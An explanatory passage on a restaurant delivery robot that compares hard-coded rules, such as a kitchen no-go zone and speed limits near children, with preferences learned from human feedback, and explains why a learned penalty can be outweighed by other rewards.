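A kitchen penalty of 1.0 best fitted the staff's ten answers. It keeps the robot out of the kitchen when the detour takes 30 steps, but not when the salad bar lengthens the detour to 60. A manager who marks the kitchen as a no-go zone on the robot's map gets the right behaviour in both layouts without answering any questions.

For the kitchen, a fixed rule is better than feedback. The owner knows the rule in advance and can state it exactly, the robot can check its position against it, and ordinary deliveries don't justify exceptions. The rule also applies where nobody is watching, and it doesn't change when diners answer more questions than the owner. Feedback would take longer and would teach the robot a penalty that other rewards could outweigh, when the owner wanted a ban.

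A robot can use both declared rules and human feedback. CRAFT is designed to store the rules separately, so that nothing the robot learns from feedback can relax them and a successful delivery can't override a prohibition. However, this part of the system is only partly built, and Zhang and colleagues made no claims about safety.

Feedback is more useful for criteria that people can't easily put into numbers, such as how closely the robot may pass a chair or how fast it may turn with a full bowl. The owner can still set a top speed and use feedback to find the best speed below it, much as Dance and Choi did in their café.

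Feedback can also reveal missing rules. An owner who never thought about the kitchen may object the first time the robot carries soup through it. Marking the kitchen as a no-go zone then makes more sense than collecting a hundred more comparisons. If the owner later wants an exception, such as for urgent medicine, they would have to add it to the rule too.

Some hazards, such as a child who might walk into the aisle, have no fixed place on the map, so nobody can draw a zone around them. The owner can instead require the robot to slow down near people and stop at a set distance from them. These limits work only if the robot detects the child in time. Within them, feedback could still teach the robot whether to wait for the child to pass or take another aisle.
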